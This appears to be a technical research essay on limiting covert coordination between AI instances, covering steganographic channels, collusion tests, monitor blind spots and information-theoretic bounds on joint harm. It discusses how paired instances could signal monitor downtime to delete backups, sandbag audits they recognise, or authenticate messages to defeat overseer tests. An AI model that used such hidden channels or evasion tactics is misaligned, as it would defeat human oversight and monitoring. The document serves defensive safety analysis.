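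A customer who names her mother in a blog post about the family may therefore put her account at risk. If she names her grandmother instead, she still reveals a surname, but it is useless for getting into her account. The names alone don't show which one is dangerous. Jamroga and Tabatabaei add in a footnote that the maternal grandmother's maiden name could endanger the *mother's* account.

They model both cases as games in which the customer's mother has one of two possible maiden names and the intruder can read the blog before trying to log in. Neither game satisfies noninterference, because what the intruder reads depends on what the customer did. But the intruder has a guaranteed strategy for logging in only if the post reveals the mother's maiden name.

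Jamroga and Tabatabaei call a system "effectively secure" if the attackers have no strategy that is sure to defeat the system's goal. To find out whether leaked information makes an attack possible, they construct an ideal version of the game with the same states, actions and transitions, but merge some of the attackers' observations so that the system satisfies noninterference. They prove that there is always exactly one way to do this with the least merging, and give an algorithm that finds it in polynomial time. They rejected a simpler ideal in which the attackers see nothing, because it would also hide things the attackers may legitimately see, such as their own bank balance.

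The information flow counts as secure if the attackers can force the harm in both versions or in neither. The grandmother's name passes this test, since the intruder can't be sure of getting in in either version. The mother's name fails because it makes the attack possible only in the real version. If the bank accepted any name, the intruder could get in in both versions, so the information flow would pass even though the account was unprotected. The analyst therefore has to check effective security as well.

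In the bank example, the customer leaks the name by accident, whereas A and B are on the same side. The comparison still works if A joins the attackers and the ideal version removes every effect of A's hidden choices on what B sees. With four codes and four wordings, the pair can guarantee that they open the safe in the real game but not in the ideal one, so the hidden channel is responsible. With three wordings, they can't guarantee it in either game, so the information flow passes the test, even though the channel raises their chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. Like the ATL formula, this test counts only attacks that are certain to succeed.

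### How much the receiver gains

Anwar and colleagues measure a hidden signal by how much it improves decisions. An auditor chooses a task with known correct answers and a way to score it. A receiver that can decode the signal attempts the task with and without the message. So does a "Sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Let U be the best average score that an agent can achieve. The steganographic gap is

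(U with message − U without, for the receiver) − (U with message − U without, for the Sentinel).

In the safe example with four codes, suppose the task is to name the code and a correct answer scores one point. If A has two wordings, B's best score rises from 1/4 to 1/2 while the Sentinel's stays at 1/4, so the gap is 1/4. With four wordings, the gap is 3/4. A 100-bit hidden message unrelated to the code would give a gap of zero. The gap can therefore be larger for one useful bit than for a large amount of useless data, which Anwar and colleagues consider an advantage for safety work.

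They tested the measure on the six signals they had trained a model to hide in loan summaries. The trained reader's accuracy was 27 to 52 percentage points above the Sentinel's. Part of the largest gap came from the Sentinel's difficulty with an unfamiliar writing style. When the Sentinel rewrote the summaries in its own style beforehand, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which would cut the gap from 52 to about 35 points.

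The choice of Sentinel matters even more when the code is common knowledge. In another experiment, a model learned to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants, without mentioning nationality. The untrained base model could predict loan decisions from the tone as well as the trained model could, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues conclude that such a signal is public and therefore not steganographic. But if A and B use a convention that every copy of their model understands, a Sentinel that is also a copy will understand it too, and the gap will be zero even if the signal lets B cause harm.

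Anwar and colleagues also proved that the measure has blind spots, including when the audit leaves out something the receiver will know later. Suppose the code is 0 or 1, and a display beside the keypad will show a random digit, 0 or 1, that A already knows. A uses a secret key shared with B to send an encrypted bit that shows whether the code matches the digit. If the auditor replays the message without the display, even B learns nothing about the code, so the gap is zero. At the keypad, B sees the digit and can use the decrypted bit to work out the code.

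A second proof shows that for any finite list of audit tasks, some hidden message has a gap of zero on all of them and a positive gap on another task. Adding tasks can only shrink the set of messages that go undetected. The measure also requires that the auditor can replay messages safely and that their effects appear during the test. A receiver that recognises the audit could hide those effects by deliberately performing badly.

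### Partners and outsiders

An auditor who doesn't know which fact matters can still check whether B reacts to something that an outsider would ignore. Denamganaï's rewording test does this by measuring how much B and an outsider each change their behaviour when a message is reworded. The change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action before and after rewording. For example, if B holds its price 80% of the time after the original message and 20% after the reworded one, and otherwise lowers it, the change is 0.6. The score is B's change minus the outsider's.

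In Denamganaï's simulated markets, the code was the first letter of a remark sent each hour. S meant the partner should hold its price, and L meant the partner should lower it. One bit an hour was enough to steer the partner's pricing in most cases. The test still detected the code when the sender also stated an intention in plain words, with a score of 0.48 when the words agreed with the letter and 0.53 when they contradicted it.

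Reading the messages worked much worse. A monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5 found no collusion in any of the 50 markets when it read only the sender's messages. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding, because the other sellers openly discussed minimum prices.

The score shows that B uses a private code, but not how much harm results. A code that changes a harmless action could score as high as one that opens the safe. The test also misses codes carried by a message's meaning, because rewording leaves them intact. In markets where two sellers shared a bonus but had no code, the test correctly found none, although the sellers' incentives still favoured collusion. Agents that expect the test could authenticate their messages, so that B recognises an altered one and doesn't act on it. Schroeder de Witt makes the same point about overseers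 who pose as a partner to test for collusion.

### What each measure needs to know

| Measure | What the analyst has to supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon capacity | a model of the channel | harm from a few well-chosen bits |
| Small message criterion | the length of a damaging message, a deadline and an accuracy | a shorter message that is also damaging |
| Effective security | a complete game and a stated harm | attacks that are likely but not certain to succeed |
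| Steganographic gap | a relevant task, correct answers, a suitable Sentinel and the conditions in which B will act | harms outside the task, and codes that the Sentinel also understands |
| Partner–outsider test | logged prompts, a paraphraser and an outsider without the code | codes in the meaning, and how serious the harm is |

The last two measure what particular agents do, so they can reveal collusion that an analyst's model left out. A low score isn't an upper bound on what the same agents could do with another code. Effective security covers every strategy in the model, including ones no agent has tried, but only if the model is right.

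### Limits that start from the harm

Schroeder de Witt is right that we can't infer that little harm can result just because at most one bit can leak. But we can still state the harm first and then work out the most that one bit could contribute to it.

In the example of the safe with four codes and two wordings, A could tell B whether the code is odd, whether it is above 2 or whether it is exactly 1. Even if A chooses the most useful of these facts and B knows which one A has chosen, the pair's best chance is still 1/2, because this limit covers every pair of strategies.

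A general limit of this kind can't use Shannon capacity alone. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage (2018)* explains that Shannon capacity counts only messages the receiver can reconstruct reliably, and is generally lower than "maximal leakage", which has no such requirement. The analyst therefore needs a measure of how much the leak can improve the receiver's chance of guessing correctly, such as min-capacity.

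Sometimes the resulting limit is useless. If the safe has only two possible codes, one reliable bit makes success certain. The defender must then remove the channel or change the rest of the system, for example by using a longer code or requiring a second person's approval. Schroeder de Witt likewise recommends designing systems to limit harm even where nobody can guarantee confinement.

The objection still applies to harms that the analyst failed to consider. A may notice a dangerous fact that nobody listed as a secret. It helps to define the harm as an outcome, such as "the backups are gone", because the analyst then doesn't have to guess whether A will send a password, a file name or news that the monitor is down. The calculation covers all of them, but only if the model includes the monitor's downtime and A's ability to see it. If the analyst left these out, the calculated limit could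 be far below the real risk.

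## From a limit on bits to a limit on joint success

An analyst can turn a limit on hidden messages into a limit on how likely A and B are to cause a stated harm. The analyst only has to work out how well the pair could do if B had to guess every message, and doesn't need to know their code or which fact A will choose to send.

### The guessing bound

Suppose A can send B a hidden message at T fixed times during a run, and each message is one of M symbols. (If B can notice that A sent nothing, silence counts as a symbol.) Everyone else follows fixed rules, which may involve chance. Let p be the highest probability of harm that A and B can reach with the channel, and p₀ the highest they can reach without it. Then

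p ≤ Mᵀ p₀.

To prove this, we cut the channel but let A and B keep the strategies that were best with it. A acts as if it were still sending messages, and B draws T symbols at random and acts as if it had received them. For any course of events that led to harm with the channel, B draws the symbols it would have received with probability 1/Mᵀ, and everything else then happens with the same probability as before. Each harmful course of events is therefore at least 1/Mᵀ times as likely as it was with the channel. So A and B can cause harm with probability at least p/Mᵀ without any channel, and p₀ cannot be lower than that.

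This derivation does not come from a published paper, although the idea is simple enough that somebody has probably used it before. It depends on these conditions:

- B may act at random. If the others' rules really are fixed, one particular list of guesses does at least as well as the average, so B could also use that list every time. But an opponent that adapts to B could exploit a fixed list, and B then needs random numbers that the opponent can't see.
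- The payoff is never negative. The proof ignores everything that happens after a wrong guess, which is safe only if a wrong guess cannot count against the pair.
- The overseer cannot see the hidden choice. Otherwise, a message could change what the overseer does, and B's guessing would not reproduce that. The analyst can get round this by calculating p₀ for a game in which A still picks a symbol and the overseer still reacts to it, but B doesn't see it.
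- The factor counts every pattern that B could receive. If A can choose when to send, Mᵀ is too small. One two-variant message in any of ten rounds gives a factor of 21.

The condition on payoffs matters for instances that want to avoid being caught. In the example of the monitor that is down for one hour in a hundred, suppose that in a given hour B gains 1 if it deletes the backups while the monitor is down and loses 1 if the monitor catches it. Without a signal, B does best to do nothing, for a payoff of 0. If A can tell B whether the monitor is down, the expected payoff rises to 0.01, which breaks the bound because any multiple of 0 is 0. The probability of harm still obeys the bound, because a reckless B that always tried would succeed 1% of the time. The analyst therefore has to calculate p₀ from the most reckless strategy available, even if the real instances never attack without a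 signal.

A bound in bits can now help prove that ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm is false. If the formula were true, p would be 1 however the others behaved, so p₀ would be at least 1/Mᵀ. An analyst can therefore refute the formula by finding some behaviour of the others that keeps p₀ below 1/Mᵀ. In the safe example with four equally likely codes, p₀ is 1/4, so this refutes the formula for three wordings but not for four, at which point the formula becomes true.

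The bound also implies that if A and B have no chance of causing the harm without the hidden channel, whatever strategies they use, they have no chance with it either, because p is zero when p₀ is zero. This is a reason to remove dangerous actions from both instances altogether, where the task allows it.

### A 40-bit code and a single bit

Suppose the safe has a random 40-bit code, B has one try, and A can send ten one-bit messages. Without the messages, B opens the safe with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The messages can multiply this probability by at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to 2⁻³⁰, or just under one in a billion. A and B can reach this limit if A sends the first ten bits of the code and B guesses the other thirty.

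Now suppose the code is a single fair bit and A can send B one bit. B's chance of success without the message is 1/2 and the factor is 2, so the limit is 1. The bound therefore excludes no success rate, and A and B do succeed every time.

This is where the strategic confinement objection bites. A small leak allows full damage when B could already have caused the harm with a fair amount of luck. To keep the probability of harm below a tolerated level δ, the defender can allow at most

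log₂(δ/p₀)

hidden bits in total. If δ is one in a million, this comes to 20 bits for the 40-bit code. For the fair bit, the result is negative, meaning that the system is too dangerous even without a channel. If B could cause a harm by luck once in 1,000 runs and the defender tolerates 1%, the allowance is 3.3 bits.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes a program in which both cases occur at once. It stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one password and its user. An attacker's chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, and the chance of naming at least one user's password rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024. Alvim and colleagues therefore also measure leaks by the difference between the chances before and after, which is tiny for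 the whole database and about 0.999 for a single password.

Because the factor is the same for every harm, the analyst doesn't have to predict which fact A will send. This addresses Schroeder de Witt's concern that AI instances may choose their own target, even if A picks the target halfway through the run. But p₀ differs between harms, so the analyst still has to calculate it for every harm that matters.

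*Bounding Two-Way Average Communication Cost of Simulating Quantum Correlations* (2026) derives a minimum for how much two separated players must have communicated if they win a game more often than they could without communicating. An investigator could use the guessing bound in the same way, to infer hidden communication from the instances' success rate. If two instances succeed half the time in opening a safe with a 10-bit code, they need at least log₂(0.5 × 1,024) = 9 bits of hidden communication, unless B has learnt something about the code from another source.

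### The published theorem on gain functions

Researchers in quantitative information flow have proved a closely related result. They describe an attacker's aim with a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value of action w when the secret is x. For a safe, the gain is 1 if the attacker types the right code and 0 otherwise. Other gain functions give credit for a near miss, for part of the secret or for success within several tries.

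If the secret x has probability π(x), an attacker who sees nothing can expect at most

V = max over w of Σ π(x) g(w, x), summed over x.

Suppose the attacker sees the output y of a channel. Let S be the sum of maxₓ p(y|x) over all outputs y. The logarithm of S is the channel's min-capacity. By the theorem, the attacker's expected gain is at most S × V, for every distribution of the secret and every non-negative gain function.

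The proof takes one line. With the channel, the attacker's best expected gain is the sum on the left:

Σ_y max_w Σₓ π(x) p(y|x) g(w, x) ≤ Σ_y [maxₓ p(y|x)] × V = S × V.

For each output, we replace p(y|x) with its largest value over all secrets. This can only increase the sum, and the remaining factor is the expected gain of an attacker who has seen no output.

Alvim and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves the same kind of limit for an attacker who wants to know any function of the secret, even a random one, and is rewarded according to the probability it gave the right answer. According to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), no smaller factor would work in general, because every channel reaches its min-capacity for some secret and some aim.

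A noiseless channel with Mᵀ possible messages has S = Mᵀ, so the theorem and the guessing bound agree. The theorem covers one secret, one observation and one decision. A longer run also fits if A learns nothing new during the run, because B's whole plan can then count as one decision. The guessing argument also covers messages that depend on what happens during the run, such as A telling B that its last attempt nearly triggered an alarm.

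The theorem also suggests how to extend the guessing bound to noisy channels. B draws output y with probability maxₓ p(y|x)/S, rather than drawing all symbols equally often. For any input, the channel produces y with at most S times this probability, so T independent uses of the channel raise the pair's chance of success by a factor of at most Sᵀ. For example, the paraphraser that leaves A's wording unchanged nine times in ten has S = 4 × 0.925 = 3.7, so one use raises a chance of 1/4 to at most 0.925, as in the direct calculation.

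Mestel had already extended the theory to systems in which both users act repeatedly by treating the sender's whole strategy as the input. He also proved that the receiver gains nothing by choosing its strategy at random. Computing the capacity of such systems remained an open problem when they involved chance or more than two users.

The limit also covers facts that A never reads directly. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel's capacity limits what an attacker can learn about anything correlated with its input. If A reads a log of server load that happens to show when the monitor is down, the same factor applies to that downtime.

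### What Shannon's average does to a single event

The formula needs min-capacity because Shannon capacity can give a limit that is too low. For example, suppose a channel flips one symbol in ten, and A uses it three times to help B guess a 10-bit code. The Shannon capacity is 0.531 bits per use, or 1.593 bits in all, which would suggest a factor of 3.02 and a maximum success rate of 0.29%. But A can send three bits of the code. All three arrive intact with probability 0.729, and B then has to guess the other seven, so the pair succeeds 0.57% of the time, nearly twice the supposed limit. Min-capacity gives the correct factor, 1.8³ = 5.832, and a limit of 0.57%, which is the success rate this strategy achieves.

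A Shannon average does support a weaker limit, in which a small amount is added to p₀. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, quote Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two quantities can be from independent if their mutual information is small. Applied to a single exchange in which the message reveals at most I bits about the secret on average, it gives

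p ≤ p₀ + √(0.35 × I).

If I is 0.01 bits, B's chance rises by at most 5.9 percentage points. For a fair bit, the limit on B's chance is therefore 55.9%, which may be good enough. For a 40-bit code, it is 5.9%, a very weak limit given that B's chance without the channel is one in a trillion. No calculation from the average alone could bring the limit close to one in a trillion, because a channel that reveals the whole code once in 4,000 runs and nothing in the others also leaks an average of 0.01 bits, and it raises B's chance to 1 in 4,000.

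### When A can signal only through its moves

So far, A has had spare choices, such as wordings, that it could use to signal without acting any worse. If a defender removes them all, A can still signal through its ordinary actions, but it may have to act badly to be understood. In *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, Gossner, Hernández and Neyman (2006) studied repeated games in which one player knows more than another about a changing state and can pass on some of this knowledge, though doing so either lowers payoffs or is limited. They worked out which payoffs the players can reach in equilibrium.

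A simple game shows the role of entropy. In each round, a coin toss decides which of two servers is unguarded. A knows all the tosses in advance, while B learns each result only after the round. Both see each other's past moves. A round is a success if both choose the unguarded server. If A always chooses correctly, B has to guess, and the pair succeeds in half of the rounds. They can do better if, in every other round, A uses its move to show B which server will be unguarded next instead of choosing the one that is unguarded now. They then succeed in every round that A has signalled and in a quarter of the rest, or 62.5% overall.

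To find the limit, let X be the unguarded server in a typical round, Y the server A chooses and Z the server B chooses. Then

H(X,Y|Z) ≥ H(X).

Over a whole run, the joint uncertainty about the tosses and A's moves is at least the uncertainty about the tosses alone, which is H(X) per round. B's choice Z depends only on earlier rounds, so knowing those rounds leaves no more uncertainty about the current X and Y than knowing Z does. The average of H(X,Y|Z) is therefore at least the joint uncertainty per round.

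Suppose the pair succeeds in a fraction s of the rounds. Given B's choice, there is one successful combination of X and Y and three unsuccessful ones, so H(X,Y|Z) is at most

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) + (1 − s) log₂ 3.

This must be at least 1 bit, the entropy of the coin toss, so s can be at most about 0.81. With long enough codes, A and B can get arbitrarily close to this limit. So even if a defender removes every spare wording, they can still do well above the 50% they could reach without signalling.

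In *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder*, Le Treust and Tomala (2019) describe how earlier researchers used mutual information to solve a sender–receiver game with common interests, and how information theorists then developed the result into a general problem of coordination. In *Coordination Capacity*, Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009) ask which joint patterns of action the members of a network can produce if each link between them has a limited rate. Suppose there is a single link from A to B, and in every round B has to match a new fair bit that only A sees. B's actions cannot contain more information about the bits than the link has delivered. At 0.1 bits per round, B can therefore match at most 68.4% of the bits in the long run, and matching 90% requires 0.531 bits per round.

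These limits are averages over many rounds, so they don't protect against a harm that has to happen only once. At an average of 0.1 bits per round, A can send nothing for nine rounds and then send B one bit without error in the tenth. B will be right in the one round that matters, even though its average success over the ten rounds is hardly better than chance.

Le Treust and Tomala study a sender and receiver with different goals. When the channel is noiseless and the receiver has no information of its own, the sender's best disclosure takes a fixed number of bits, and the sender gains nothing from extra capacity. Two AI instances with different goals may therefore use less of a hidden channel than a team would. The guessing bound still applies to them because it covers all pairs of strategies.

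### Memory as a source of coordination

A and B can also coordinate against a monitor that has forgotten part of their shared past. Bavly and Peretz study players who remember only a fixed number of earlier rounds. Their main example has the same form as the earlier game of two servers and a monitor, in which the pair's chance of success is 1/4 without coordination and 1/2 with it.

A and B choose their strategies randomly and independently before the game, and they have no outside channel. If the monitor remembers every round, their next moves look independent to it, and it can hold them to 1/4. If its memory is limited, the pair may be able to repeat a pattern so long that the monitor never sees all of it. Peretz proved in 2013 that for any fixed multiple, there is a game in which the pair coordinates almost perfectly against a monitor with that multiple of their memory.

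Bavly and Peretz prove that the average mutual information between the pair's moves, as the monitor sees them, is at most proportional to k/m, where k is the pair's memory and m the monitor's, both in rounds. For the two-server game, their general bound limits average success to about 34% when m is 1,000 times k and both memories are long. When m is only 100 times k, the bound is above the 50% that the pair could achieve with perfect coordination, so it adds no protection. In practice, the monitor should keep much longer records than the instances do, although this doesn't help if the instances share a secret random number.

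Coding theorems can also show what a team can do. In *An Achievable Rate Region for the Broadcast Wiretap Channel*, Le Treust, Zaidi and Lasaulce (2011) use one to calculate a payoff level that opponents in a long four-player game can hold another player to. Such a result can refute a claim that a system is safe but can't prove it, because the opponents may have better strategies than the coding scheme in the theorem.

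### From a list of channels to a guarantee

Suppose A knows the random 128-bit key to a vault, and B may try up to 1,000 keys. A sends B 20 reports on a fixed schedule through a canonical interface with 17 possible outputs, and nobody else acts on the reports before B's last attempt.

1. List every way in which A can affect what B sees.
2. Enforce a limit on each of these channels that holds whatever A does.
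3. Enter the limits in the game, together with what each player sees and remembers.
4. Compute or bound the highest probability with which A and B can cause the harm.
5. State the guarantee and everything it assumes.

There are 17²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁴, possible sequences of reports. Without the reports, B's best chance is 1,000/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. The pair's chance of opening the vault is at most the product of these two numbers, 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 84 billion. This bound covers deliberately wrong reports, codes A and B agreed in advance, and any convention they share through training.

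Small changes to the system can weaken this guarantee or destroy it.

| Change | Limit on the pair's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 84 billion |
| A can also send each report either on time or slightly late | 1 in 80,000 |
| A can choose among four delays for each report | none |
| A sends 28 reports | 8% |
| A sends 29 reports | none |
| A second instance that knows the key sends B another 20 reports | none |
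| B can guess the key once in a million runs, because a person chose it | none |
| The interface fails completely in one run in a million | about 1 in a million |

The first step is the hardest to check, because an analyst can prove that a model contains no other channels but not that the model includes everything the machines do. A missing channel multiplies the limit on joint success. Even the choice to send each report late or on time raises the limit by a factor of about a million. Channels may also run through other parts of the system, such as a shared file, a tool that both instances call, or a third instance that passes on what it reads.

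At the second step, the limit has to hold for every message A could write, including messages that nobody has tested. A parser can provide such a limit, but a language model that paraphrases free text can't yet. Limiting each pair of instances separately isn't enough. If ten instances can each send B a harmless amount of information, the analyst has to count what they can send together, as well as any messages that B sends back.

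The most likely mistake at the third step is to limit the bits per hour or per message without counting the total. A long run quickly uses up the allowance. Suppose that A may send one fixed signal, meaning "the monitor is down", at most once, in any of 100 hours. Each hour, the monitor has an independent 1% chance of being down, and B gets only one attempt. Without the signal, B succeeds 1% of the time. With it, B can wait until the monitor is down, and succeeds 63% of the time. Bits sent in earlier runs still count if B keeps notes and the key stays the same.

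The fourth step needs probabilities, which plain ATL lacks. Probabilistic versions of the logic add a threshold, as in

¬⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ P>δ [F harm],

which states that A and B have no strategies that make the harm more than δ likely. When all players see the full state, algorithms and working software exist for formulas of this kind. With a partial view and no limit on the length of play, no algorithm can decide in general whether even a single player can reach a goal with a probability above a given threshold. Without probabilities, a single player with a partial view was still manageable. A fixed number of rounds makes the probabilistic problem decidable again, but for two or more players with separate views, provably no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

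The guessing bound often avoids this difficulty, because it only requires p₀, the pair's best chance without the channel. In the vault example, the analyst can calculate p₀ by hand. When p₀ is hard to find, the analyst can overestimate it by assuming B sees everything except the secret and whatever would reveal it. But if both instances have legitimate access to related data, p₀ may be so large that the bound is useless.

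For the vault, the guarantee at the fifth step would be roughly that no strategies of A and B open it with probability above 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, provided that the key is random, B has no other information about the key, the interface and the schedule work, and A sends B at most 20 reports while the key is in use. This guarantee covers only the vault. A different harm in the same system, such as B switching off a monitor during its downtime, needs its own p₀ and may have no useful limit.

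### Published work on parts of the procedure

*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) combines logic and information measures most closely. It defines ATLH, an extension of ATL whose formulas can express how uncertain a player is. Uncertainty is given by Hartley's measure, the logarithm of the number of possibilities the player cannot rule out. In the safe example with four codes, B starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and a formula can express that A and B are able to reduce it to 1 bit in the next round.

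ATLH describes how much a player knows, but not how likely it is to act successfully on that knowledge. After A sends one bit through the channel that flips one symbol in ten, B still can't rule out either value, so its uncertainty in Hartley's sense is unchanged. But B can now guess the bit correctly nine times in ten.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2022), in *Information Leakage Games*, do include probabilities. They model an attacker and a defender who both influence a channel, with the leak as the payoff, and provide free software that computes the best strategies for each side. They also find that a defender who chooses at random between two channels, and hides the choice, may leak less than with either channel alone, which could help at the second step. For example, a formatter might pass on A's bit unchanged or flip it. If B knows which, it learns the bit, but if the formatter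 decides by tossing a fair coin in secret each time, B learns nothing. However, these games have a single attacker who wants information, not a team that uses information to cause something else.

None of these works starts with a list of hidden channels and derives a numerical limit on what several AI instances can jointly bring about. The parts of this procedure belong to fields that mostly publish separately, so a complete example may exist without being well known. The incident-routing system of Pandey and colleagues would be a natural test case, because its parser already limits each message to one of 17 forms. Somebody would still have to specify a harm, find the other channels between the sender and the receiver, and work out how often the receiver could cause that harm by luck.
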